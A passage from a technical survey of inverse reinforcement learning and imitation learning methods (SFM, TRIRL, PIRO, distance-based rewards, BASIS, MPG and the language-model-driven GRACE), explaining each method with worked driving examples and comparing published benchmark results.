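which makes an action likelier if its successor features point towards the expert. After each small step, the learner recalculates the gap.

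The learner also needs an up-to-date estimate of μ(π). Jain and colleagues proved that

μ(π) = E[ ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′) ] / (1 − γ)

where the transitions from s to s′ can come from old policies in a replay buffer, as long as the current policy chooses a and a′. Over a run, the discounted terms cancel except for those of the first state, just as they do in potential shaping.

Abbeel and Ng's weights also point from the learner towards the expert, but their learner then solves the whole reinforcement learning problem for those weights. For example, the expert driver who tosses a coin between the garage and the café has feature expectations of 3.645 and 4.455. A learner that always parks in the garage has 7.29 and 0.81, so the gap is −3.645 for the garage and +3.645 for the café. The best policy for these weights always parks at the café. This reverses the signs of the gap, so the next policy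 goes back to the garage. Abbeel and Ng stop this alternation by keeping every policy and mixing them. SFM keeps one policy and makes it slightly more likely to stay at the café, so the gap shrinks gradually.

A single policy also has limits. The main version of SFM uses deterministic policies, which can't choose actions at random. The closest one on the street moves between the café and the garage at every step, for totals of 3.84 and 4.26. These totals are within 0.27 of the expert's feature expectations, although the expert never drives this way.

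The other big difference from the 2004 method is that SFM learns its features, 128 of them, while it learns the policy. The most successful version trains the features to predict the next state, given the action. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that closes the feature gap with the expert earns as much reward as the expert, as in Abbeel and Ng's proof. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures the true reward is a weighted sum of learned features.

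### One demonstration without actions

Because the features depend only on the state, SFM doesn't need the expert's actions. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated robots are much like those in the MuJoCo benchmark. The top score is 1,000. Each learner got one demonstration and a million steps of practice. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, so no method could gain from a reward that favours longer or shorter runs.

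The table averages the published scores within each group of tasks. GAIfO is a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input. MM is an adversarial method that uses single states, and OPOLO adds a model that predicts the missing actions.

| Method | Uses expert's actions | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | No | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
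| GAIfO | No | 831 | 564 | 709 | 676 |
| MM | No | 839 | 630 | 511 | 624 |
| OPOLO | No | 833 | 315 | 801 | 613 |
| Cloning | Yes | 224 | 168 | 67 | 139 |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 4 | 240 | 63 | 122 |

SFM had the best average score on six of the ten tasks, and most of its lead comes from the four-legged robot. Its scores also depended less on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. When Jain and colleagues used an older, weaker one, SFM's average fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562 and MM's from 624 to 420.

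SFM's performance depended much more on the features. With features from a random, untrained network, it averaged 553. Features trained to predict which action led from one state to the next did well on the walker but failed on the quadruped, for an average of 555. Three of the six kinds of features that Jain and colleagues tried would have put SFM behind GAIfO. They compared the features using the true reward, which someone with only a demonstration could not do.

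### Keeping the reward and the policy in step

Maximum causal entropy IRL is reliable but slow, because it solves a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. GAIL avoids this by making small policy updates, but as a result its policy is never optimal for any of the rewards along the way. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also takes small policy steps, but after each one it has a reward for which the current policy is optimal.

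Each round of their method, TRIRL, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier like GAIL's discriminator, and use it to estimate log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the log of how much more often the expert visits each state-action pair.
2. Form a trial reward r̃ = (1 − ε) r + εβ log(ρ_E/ρ_π), where r is the current reward, ε is the step size and β is a scaling constant.
3. Find the policy that does best under r̃, with the usual bonus for randomness, among policies close to the current one. Closeness here means a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. This allowed neighbourhood is the "trust region".
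4. Discard r̃ and redo the reward update with the smaller step ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back. If the limit made no difference, η is zero and the step stays the same.

The new policy is then the best one anywhere, not just nearby, for the corrected reward. To see why, replace the limit in step 3 with a penalty of η times the divergence from the old policy. This penalty adds η log π_old to the reward and multiplies the bonus for randomness by 1 + η. After dividing through by 1 + η, the new policy is the unrestricted optimum for

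(r̃ + η log π_old) / (1 + η)

The old policy was optimal for r, so log π_old equals r plus a potential-shaping term, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Replacing log π_old with r gives

(r̃ + ηr) / (1 + η) = (1 − ε/(1 + η)) r + ε/(1 + η) × β log(ρ_E/ρ_π)

which is the original update with the smaller step.

Suppose a driver makes a single choice between the garage and the café. The learner starts with no reward for either and picks each half the time. The scaled signal from the classifier favours the garage by 4. With ε = 0.5, the trial reward favours it by 2, and the best policy for that reward would choose the garage 88% of the time. If the trust region allows only 62%, η is 3. The corrected step is 0.5/(1 + η) = 0.125, so the corrected reward favours the garage by 0.5. The best policy for the corrected reward chooses the garage 62% of the time, which is the limit set by the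 trust region.

TRIRL's reward builds up over the rounds, so it depends on many earlier classifiers. It eventually settles at β log(ρ_E/ρ_π). With β = 1,000, a state-action pair earns a reward of about 1 if the expert visits it just 0.1% more often than the learner. The reward therefore still differs between pairs when the learner matches the expert almost perfectly, whereas GAIL's becomes the same for every pair.

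In theory, every round brings the learner's occupancy measure closer to the expert's. Diwan and colleagues say that this guarantee doesn't fully hold for neural networks, because the classifier only estimates the ratio. Their best version also departs from the theory by limiting the policy's change in each state, rather than on average.

### Results with 30 demonstrations

Diwan and colleagues tested TRIRL on five MuJoCo tasks and on simulations of two commercial robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1. For most tasks they recorded 30 demonstrations from a trained policy. The G1 learned from motion-capture recordings without actions, about 35 of walking and 9 of running. The researchers ran each method with 20 random seeds and tuned it separately for each task.

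On Ho and Ermon's scale, where the expert scores 1, TRIRL had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.79. GAIL, the best of the older methods in this comparison, had 0.33, which gives the 2.4-fold gain reported in the TRIRL paper's abstract. A simpler version of TRIRL with a fixed penalty scored 0.63, and AIRL scored 0.17.

GAIL's score is lower than expected, given that Ho and Ermon's original version matched the expert on several of the same robots with four subsampled demonstrations. One possible reason is that Diwan and colleagues gave every method the extra state for finished runs, which removes the advantage GAIL gets from its positive reward. The harder robots also lower the average. The factor of 2.4 therefore applies to these tasks and this implementation.

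The gain doesn't mean that TRIRL needs fewer demonstrations. When Diwan and colleagues tested 1, 10 and 30 demonstrations on the MuJoCo tasks, TRIRL scaled roughly as well as the earlier methods, apart from one that did much worse with little data. TRIRL also needs a lot of practice, with training on Ant taking about 30 million steps, compared with the million that Jain and colleagues allowed on their tasks.

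TRIRL's clearest advantage is stability. GAIL usually fails when its discriminator is nearly perfect, but TRIRL benefits from an accurate classifier. On Ant, TRIRL scored well whether the classifier was trained much less or much more than the policy. Diwan and colleagues gave GAIL TRIRL's trust region and, separately, removed the reward correction from TRIRL. Both versions did poorly, which suggests the correction accounts for much of the improvement.

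They compared TRIRL with SFM on the MuJoCo tasks as well, using the official SFM code:

| Task | TRIRL | SFM |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Walker2d | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 0.70 |

SFM did worst on the four-legged Ant, although its largest lead in Jain and colleagues' own tests was on a four-legged robot. Rankings from one set of simulated tasks don't transfer reliably to another.

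### Limiting the reward step

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, put the limit on the reward instead of the policy. They start from maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), which looks for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood equals

(expert's return under r) − (best policy's return under r)

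where the best policy's return includes its bonus for randomness. The difficulty is that the best policy changes with r. A learner that adjusts r while comparing the expert with its old policy will overestimate the improvement.

Chen and colleagues proved that if no reward changes by more than d, the estimate exceeds the true log-likelihood by at most C × d, where C depends on the discount factor, the number of actions and the size of the rewards. A learner that maximises the estimate minus C × d can never lower the true likelihood.

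However, with γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant C is about 111,000. Changing every reward by up to d can improve the estimate by at most 2d/(1 − γ), or 20d here, so the penalty for any change is thousands of times larger than the possible gain. The theorem is correct, but its lower bound is highest when the reward doesn't change at all, whatever the discount factor, so a learner that followed it literally would never learn anything.

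The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable penalty. The penalty goes up if the reward changed by more than a target amount in the last round, and down if it changed by much less. Between reward updates, the learner improves its policy with several rounds of a standard algorithm rather than solving for the best policy. PIRO therefore still discourages large changes to the reward but has no guarantee of its own, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

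Chen and colleagues gave each learner one demonstration per task, except for a robot hand that had to turn a pen, where they used ten. The scores are average returns over five runs:

| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 997 | 1,632 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 508 | 418 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 4,158 | 384 |
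| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,536 | 1,034 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 1,299 | 221 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −9 | 44 |

On the first five tasks, ML-IRL was already close to the expert with one demonstration, so limiting the reward step helps only modestly there. The mazes are better evidence for PIRO because ML-IRL failed in them, although PIRO was also far from the expert in the medium maze. The pen task shows that ten demonstrations can be too few.

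The comparison may favor PIRO somewhat, because Chen and colleagues did not retune the other methods for each task. They kept those methods' original settings, apart from using standard batch sizes and training lengths. PIRO is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

### Rewarding closeness to a demonstration

The methods so far all train a model to infer the reward. Measuring how far the learner's states are from the expert's takes less computation. According to *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026), comparisons based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in GAIL, can be uninformative when the learner and the expert visit very different states. For example, a car one cell from the garage and a car a mile away may get the same score, while a distance measure would still distinguish them.

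The usual distance comes from optimal transport, which asks how much work it would take to turn one pile of earth into another. Here the piles are the states in two runs. The calculation matches each learner state s_i to expert states e_j, with shares m_ij that give every state in a run equal weight, so as to minimise the total distance moved:

W = min over m of Σ m_ij × distance(s_i, e_j)

The reward for s_i is minus its own part of this cost, Σ_j m_ij × distance(s_i, e_j).

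*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) first used this distance, called the Wasserstein distance, with a learned reward, and reported success with just one demonstration. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) used the matching directly, so it needed no adversary. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues) later showed that a transport reward can work from states alone, without a learned model.

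Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether even the matching is needed and proposed two simpler rewards. The nearest-state reward is the negative of the distance from the learner's state to the closest state anywhere in the demonstration. Segment matching divides the demonstration into as many consecutive pieces as the learner's run has steps, and measures the distance from each learner state to the closest state in the corresponding piece.

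On the street, suppose the demonstration visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average penalty per step for three possible runs would be:

| Learner's run | Optimal transport | Nearest state | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The nearest-state reward doesn't penalise a car that never sets out, because the car stays in cell 1, which is in the demonstration. Transport does, since it has to match one of the car's states to the garage. But transport ignores order, so it doesn't penalise driving the route backwards. Only segment matching penalises both mistakes. Segment matching also needs the least computation for long runs. For two runs of 1,000 states, it requires about 1,000 distances, while transport requires a million.

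### Thirty-two tests of simple distances

Dong and colleagues first tested these rewards offline, where the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try out actions. They used 23 datasets of robot behaviour of varying quality and deleted all the rewards. The run with the highest true return in each dataset was the single demonstration. They then labelled every state with a distance reward and trained a policy with a standard offline algorithm.

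| Reward | Average score over 23 datasets |
|---|---|
| True reward | 54.2 |
| Segment matching | 53.3 |
| Transport with time limits | 53.0 |
| Nearest state | 52.7 |
| Plain transport | 51.5 |
| None (cloning) | 29.8 |

"Transport with time limits" is an earlier refinement that matches only states at similar times. The four distance rewards are nearly tied, and all come close to the true reward. With a second offline algorithm on nine of the datasets, their totals were within 1% of one another and about 5% below the total for the true reward. So neither transport nor the order of the states seems to add much in this setting.

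This setting is unusually easy, though. The datasets already contain many reasonable runs, and offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, so the reward mainly has to pick out the better parts. One demonstration is enough partly because the learner also has many unlabelled runs. Someone also has to identify the good run, and the experiment used the deleted rewards to do this.

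Dong and colleagues left the nearest-state reward out of their results because it failed on their nine robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. The learner had two demonstrations of each task and no other data, so it had to practise for itself. The reward may have failed because a learner can collect all of it by staying at the start, like the car that never sets out.

Rewards that took account of time did best. Transport with time limits succeeded in 50% of attempts on average, and a version of segment matching that compares short overlapping windows succeeded in 49%, compared with 46% for plain segment matching and 43.5% for plain transport. These results answer the question in the paper's title fairly clearly. A learner that practises needs some information about order, but can get it without solving a transport problem.

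All four distance rewards led to a higher average success rate than the tasks' own "true" reward, which gave 21%. The true reward is sparse, so on several tasks the learner rarely or never found it, while a distance reward gives some guidance at every step. On pushing with a stick, the learner never succeeded with the true reward but succeeded in at least 97% of attempts with the distance rewards. But on opening a window, it succeeded in 86% of attempts with the true reward and 25% with the best distance reward.

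Segment matching accounts for time, but it assumes that the learner moves at about the same speed as the expert. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) considers tasks where the learner must reach the same subgoals as the expert in the same order, but the demonstration's timing differs from the learner's. It argues that a transport reward based on separate moments must fail in this setting, because success depends on the whole run.

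Matching can also distort the expert's movements. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* considers a reward that averages the expert states matched to each learner state and measures the distance to that average. If the matches include a step with the left leg and a step with the right, the average may be a pose with both legs together, which the expert never used. The paper instead trains a network on the individual matches and updates it after every batch of practice.

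### Which rewards can be used again

SFM produces a policy but no reusable reward function. Its reward weights are the difference between the learner's and the expert's features, so they shrink towards zero as the learner matches the expert more closely. The learned features remain, but they describe the environment rather than the goal.

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a borderline case. It skips the reward and learns the action values Q directly, since under the softmax model these determine the policy. The reward is still implicit in them:

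r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. Extracting it requires a model of the environment, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can be inaccurate when the environment changes. In cell 3 of the street, turning right has a value of 9 and leads to the garage, which is worth 10, so the implied reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Suppose ice now makes the car stay in cell 3 half the time. The same formula with the old values gives 9 − 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.45, although nothing about the driver's preferences has changed.

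TRIRL and PIRO both produce an explicit reward. To test TRIRL's, Diwan and colleagues froze it and trained new policies from scratch, first in the original environment and then in a changed one. They scaled the scores as before:

| Task | Reward from | First training | Retrained | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 (maze flipped) |
| | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
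| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 (front legs disabled) |
| | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (headwind), 0.30 (Martian gravity) |
| | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16, −0.10 |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | – |

AIRL's rewards often failed even in the environment where it had learned them. On Hopper, AIRL's own policy beat TRIRL's, but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored only 0.12, which shows that a method can imitate well without learning a usable reward. TRIRL's rewards were much more reliable, though they too failed under Martian gravity.

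For these tests, Diwan and colleagues used a version of TRIRL whose reward is a weighted sum of features, and they suggest building such features from quantities like speed and torso height. Knowing which quantities matter is a substantial hint about the goal, so the comparison with AIRL doesn't isolate the effect of the trust region. Diwan and colleagues also say that TRIRL doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the reward caused by potential shaping.

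There is less evidence for PIRO's reward. Chen and colleagues added wind to a simulated moon-landing task and used the reward to train a new policy there. They report that the policy generally landed well, with some failures, but illustrate this with example flights rather than scores.

A distance reward is the easiest to reuse, because anyone with the demonstration can recalculate it. But it rewards being where the expert was, regardless of the expert's goal. If roadworks force the driver to take a different street home, the nearest-state and segment-matching rewards will penalise every cell of the detour. With plain transport, the reward for a state also depends on the rest of the run, so the same cell can have different rewards in different runs.

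## Fewer demonstrations through related tasks and language models

The methods described so far learn each task from scratch, so everything the learner knows about the goal has to come from the demonstrations and any features the designer supplies. People usually start with more knowledge. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) gives the example of an onlooker who sees a person walking towards a wall and guesses that the person wants to turn off the light, rather than stand in that spot.

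According to Foster and colleagues' bound on cloning, about 170 demonstrations are enough with 2²⁰ candidate policies. If experience of other tasks cut the list to 20 candidates, including the expert's policy, about 60 would be enough for the same loss.

### Learning from earlier tasks

Meta-IRL trains on many IRL problems so that a new one needs few demonstrations, and researchers have tried two main ways of doing this. In 2019, Kelvin Xu and colleagues trained a reward network whose starting weights need only a small adjustment to fit a new task. PEMIRL, which Yu and colleagues introduced the same year, summarises a demonstration as a short list of numbers and feeds that list to a reward network shared by all the tasks.

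Meta-IRL typically requires the learner to practise all the training tasks as well as see demonstrations of them. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalize and Guide* that this is often impractical. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms but would struggle to rebuild those rooms for another robot to practise in.

BASIS, a method by Abdulhai and colleagues, needs no demonstrations of the earlier tasks because the learner practises them by ordinary reinforcement learning. It learns features φ shared by all tasks, separate weights w for each task, and successor features ψ. As in SFM, w · φ gives the reward and w · ψ gives the action values.

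The learner sees the rewards during practice, so it can adjust φ and w until they predict the rewards correctly. When it gets demonstrations of a new task, it keeps φ, starts with random weights, and adjusts w and ψ to make the expert's actions as probable as possible under the softmax model.

Suppose a car has trained on two tasks, one that rewards parking in the garage and one that rewards parking at the café. Two features can describe both tasks, so the car has to learn only two weights for a new driver, even if the street has a thousand cells. But if the driver wants to stop at a bakery in cell 1, the car may have no feature for it.

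In a gridworld and two driving simulations, BASIS inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 demonstrations. In the best cases, its rewards were 10 times as accurate as those of methods that pre-train on IRL problems, and it earned 15 times as much true reward as imitation methods. But someone has to write a reward function for every practice task, which is the kind of work apprenticeship learning is supposed to avoid.

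All the approaches in this table use demonstrations of the new task and practice at it. They differ in what else they need:

| Approach | Demonstrations of related tasks | Practice at related tasks | Rewards for related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL from scratch | No | No | No |
| Meta-IRL | Yes | Yes | No |
| BASIS | No | Yes | Yes |
| MPG | Yes | No | No |

### How MPG uses recordings of other tasks

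MPG, Liu and Zhang's own method, is for tasks that vary from one attempt to the next, such as picking up mugs of different shapes from different places. A few demonstrations can't cover all the variations, so MPG builds its reward from two parts. One measures whether an action belongs to the task, and the other guides the learner back when it strays.

The first part is a discriminator, d(τ, s, a), which takes a whole demonstration τ and a state-action pair (s, a). It estimates the probability that an expert at the task shown in τ would produce that pair. If τ shows a robot opening a drawer, for example, the positive training examples are pairs from other recordings of opening a drawer. The negative examples are pairs from recordings of other tasks, such as closing a door, and from the learner's own attempts.

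An ordinary discriminator is trained on only one task, so it can memorise five demonstrations. Liu and Zhang's discriminator has to work for many tasks, which pushes it to learn how a demonstration relates to correct behaviour in general. They can then give it a demonstration of a new task and use its score as a reward.

The second part, the proximity function p(s), estimates how many steps the learner is from the nearest expert state. (Despite the name, a higher value means further away.) Measuring this directly would require trying every route, so Liu and Zhang train a network to solve a constrained problem instead:

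maximise the average of p(s) over the states the learner visits, subject to

- p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every move from s to s′ that the learner has made
- p(s) = 0 for every state in the target demonstrations

The number ζ is the cost of one step. Liu and Zhang compare the problem to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. Each chain represents a route back to the expert's states, and maximising p pulls on the chains until the shortest one is tight.

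Suppose the only demonstration on the street starts in cell 3 and ends in the garage, while the learner starts in cell 1. Cells 3 and 4 have p = 0. The move from cell 2 to cell 3 limits p in cell 2 to ζ, and the move from cell 1 to cell 2 limits p in cell 1 to 2ζ. Maximising p raises it to these limits, so in these cells p equals ζ times the number of steps to cell 3.

The limits apply only to moves the learner has made. If the car has never gone from cell 2 to cell 3, nothing limits p in cells 1 and 2, so both values rise to the maximum of 1 and the function no longer shows which way to go. Two other parts of the method make this less likely. The policy is first trained to copy the target demonstrations, and the learner's own states count as expert states if the discriminator scores them above 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the task.

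The full reward is

r(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ [p(s) − p(s′)]

with λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001 in all the main experiments. Each step towards the expert's states therefore earns an extra 0.1, and each step away costs 0.1. Driving back and forth earns nothing overall. The second term is potential shaping without the discount factor, so its main effect is to speed up learning rather than to change the goal.

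### MPG's results and the data behind them

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks: a maze, stacking one coloured block on another, and seven robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called FactorWorld, which varies the positions of the object, table and arm. They compared it with nine other methods, running each with five random seeds. The table shows each method's success rate, averaged over the nine tasks.

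| Method | How it uses the related tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | Trains the discriminator | 81.2 |
| Cloning with a demonstration as input | Pre-trains the policy | 40.7 |
| Cloning with a transformer network | Pre-trains the policy | Below 40.7 |
| Cloning | Not at all | Below 40.7 |
| GAIL | Extra negative examples | 35.9 |
| AIRL, multi-task version | Trains the discriminator | 26.1 |
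| GoalPro, which rewards progress towards the goal | Not at all | 19.0 |
| DVD, a discriminator trained only on demonstrations | Trains the discriminator | 14.6 |
| SQIL, which gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and all others 0 | Extra transitions with no reward | 14.4 |
| PEMIRL | Demonstrations and practice | 11.0 |

MPG leads the best single baseline by 40.5 points. The 24.7-point lead in the paper's abstract comes from a stricter comparison with the best baseline for each task. MPG had the highest average on eight tasks, and GoalPro beat it in the maze, by 96.0% to 94.1%. Some of the other differences are uncertain. For example, on locking a door, MPG scored 57.6% with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 31.8 points, and the best baseline scored 52.0%.

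PEMIRL's low score is weak evidence about meta-IRL in general. Liu and Zhang gave it a fixed amount of training and judged it on one target task, whereas most of the training in meta-IRL is preparation for many tasks.

MPG used two demonstrations of the target task for the maze, 25 for stacking blocks, and between 2 and 25 for the FactorWorld tasks. It also used 200 demonstrations of each related task. The maze and stacking each had three related tasks (600 demonstrations), and FactorWorld had ten (2,000 demonstrations). MPG therefore used between 24 and 1,000 related-task demonstrations for every target demonstration.

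When Liu and Zhang removed these extra recordings, the discriminator added little in most environments, and MPG did about as well as with the proximity function alone. On stacking blocks, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight did not.

Whether a library of related demonstrations is worthwhile depends on how much work the recordings take. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, while cloning, SQIL and GAIL averaged 70%, and Liu and Zhang no longer saw a clear advantage for MPG. They tested SQIL on an easier version of the tasks. If every recording takes the same effort, a library of 2,000 related demonstrations saves work over recording 200 for each new task only from about the eleventh task onwards. In these experiments, planners and hard-coded policies produced the demonstrations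 with almost no effort, but people would take much longer.

MPG does not reduce the amount of practice needed, and Liu and Zhang describe it as "fairly sample hungry" in that respect. The related recordings must also come from the same robot in the same kind of environment. The reward changes along with the policy during training, so nobody can use it to train a new policy from scratch.

### A language model that writes the reward

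A language model has already absorbed a great deal about ordinary tasks from text and code, so nobody has to collect related demonstrations for it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use one to write the reward function as a Python program, which takes a state and returns a number. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect expert runs as positive examples and runs of an agent that acts at random as negative ones. If the expert runs contain irrelevant states, the language model can first pick out those that solve the task.
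2. Show the model some of the expert runs and ask it for a first set of reward functions.
3. Give each function a fitness score for how well it separates the positive states from the negative ones.
4. Choose a function at random, favouring those with higher fitness. Show the model its code, some states it misjudged and the rewards it gave them, and ask for a corrected version.
5. Keep the fittest functions and repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.
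6. Train a policy on the best function, add the policy's runs to the negative examples and go back to step 3.

GRACE's fitness score has the same form as the objective for AIRL's discriminator. AIRL improves its reward by making small changes to a network's weights, but GRACE's reward is a program, which has no such weights to adjust. GRACE therefore uses evolutionary search, and the language model supplies the mutations.

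In one published example, an agent is rewarded for going to an object in a grid. An early version counted the agent as successful if it was next to the object, or if the object had disappeared from view. A later version gives a reward of 100 when the object is in the cell directly in front of the agent. Otherwise it gives 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object, so the reward increases as the agent gets closer. An agent that waited beside the object without facing it would receive 0.5 per step, or 50 over a run of 100 steps, which is less than the 100 it would get for finishing the task.

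### Eight demonstrations in BabyAI

Sapora and colleagues ran their main test of demonstration efficiency in BabyAI, a set of gridworld levels in which an agent follows instructions such as opening a red door. They used 17 existing levels and wrote three new ones. The demonstrations came from a program that solves the levels optimally.

For each level, GRACE produced a reward from a few expert and random runs. The reward was then tested on how accurately it distinguished expert states from negative ones in held-out runs. The table shows averages over the 20 levels.

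| Random runs | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

With one demonstration, the reward was probably little better than a guess, and with eight it was perfect or nearly so. BabyAI ends a run when the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each demonstration as positive. Eight demonstrations therefore gave the language model only eight examples of success.

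A reward can get a perfect score here and still be wrong, because an agent acting at random seldom comes close to solving a level in the wrong way. On a level where the agent must open two doors in order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. On a new level where the agent must move a red ball and a blue ball to opposite rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative example or the learner's own runs would easily fix such mistakes. They did not use step 6 in BabyAI.

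The better test is to train a policy on the reward and see whether the policy completes the level. Sapora and colleagues did this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for ten million steps. They compared GRACE, which had eight demonstrations per level, to GAIL, which had 2,000, and to PPO trained on each level's true reward.

| Levels | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
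| Average of the 17 existing levels | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Go to a red ball among other objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open a door described by its location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| New: open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| New: place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| New: move two balls to opposite rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 levels, with 250 times fewer demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was close to zero on most levels.

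Agents trained on GRACE's rewards also outperformed agents trained on the true reward on seven levels. The true reward was sparse, as in Dong and colleagues' robot-arm tests, while GRACE's rewards can also give credit for progress. When a reward led to poor training, Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to reshape it so that it rose steadily along the expert's runs. A person could have added similar rewards for progress to the true reward.

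### Whether the comparison with GAIL is fair

GRACE and GAIL received different information in BabyAI. GRACE's programs read the level as a grid of exact codes for each object's type, colour and direction or state. GAIL's reward model was a small vision-language model that Sapora and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures of the level. It had to learn to recognise a red ball from pixels before it could learn that the red ball was the goal. Some of the 2,000 demonstrations may have been used to learn to recognise objects.

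GRACE's programs can also read the instruction, and the example above extracts the target from a phrase such as "the red ball". Sapora and colleagues withheld any description of the environment, but an instruction that names the goal already provides part of the information a reward function encodes.

The simulated MuJoCo robots are a fairer test because their reward depends on numerical states rather than pictures or instructions. The table gives average returns over five seeds. GAIL and AIRL each had 200 demonstrations.

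| Task | PPO on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Most of GRACE's large advantage disappears in MuJoCo. It scored slightly higher than GAIL on the first three tasks, but its Walker scores had standard deviations of about 600, far more than the gap. On Humanoid it scored about a tenth lower than GAIL. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about the long lists of numbers in Humanoid's state. GRACE never outperformed training on the true reward, which in MuJoCo already gives credit for progress at every step.

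Sapora and colleagues don't report how many demonstrations GRACE used on these tasks, so the scores don't show that it needed fewer than GAIL. GAIL itself appears to need fewer than 200, since Ho and Ermon's version matched the expert on Hopper with four subsampled demonstrations.

GRACE also requires computation that the other methods don't. It made about 2,000 calls to a language model for each MuJoCo task, and in step 6 it trained a new policy up to ten times per task. The open-weight Qwen model did about as well as GPT-4o, so anyone with suitable hardware could run the search without paying for each call.

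A third test used the clock app on a simulated Android phone, with 12 human demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. A policy trained on GRACE's rewards did about as well as one trained on the true rewards. But all the success rates fell between roughly 0.68 and 0.72, so neither reward made much difference.

### Reading the reward as code

Unlike a neural network, a reward program lets a person check what the learner will try to do. The preprint version of *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) includes a reward that the search found for Hopper. Like the rewards in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, it is a weighted sum of simple features, but the language model chose both the features and the weights. The largest bonus is for the sixth number in the state, which is forward speed in the standard version of Hopper. The task's own reward function also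 rewards forward movement.

The printed program also contains a mistake in the line commented "Bonus for negative feature 0", which adds a negative number to the reward whenever that feature is negative and so acts as a penalty. With the other lines included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. According to the comments, the expert's values are typically negative, so the search kept a line that works against its stated purpose. A reader can find this error quickly, whereas a similar flaw in GAIL's discriminator would be very hard to spot.

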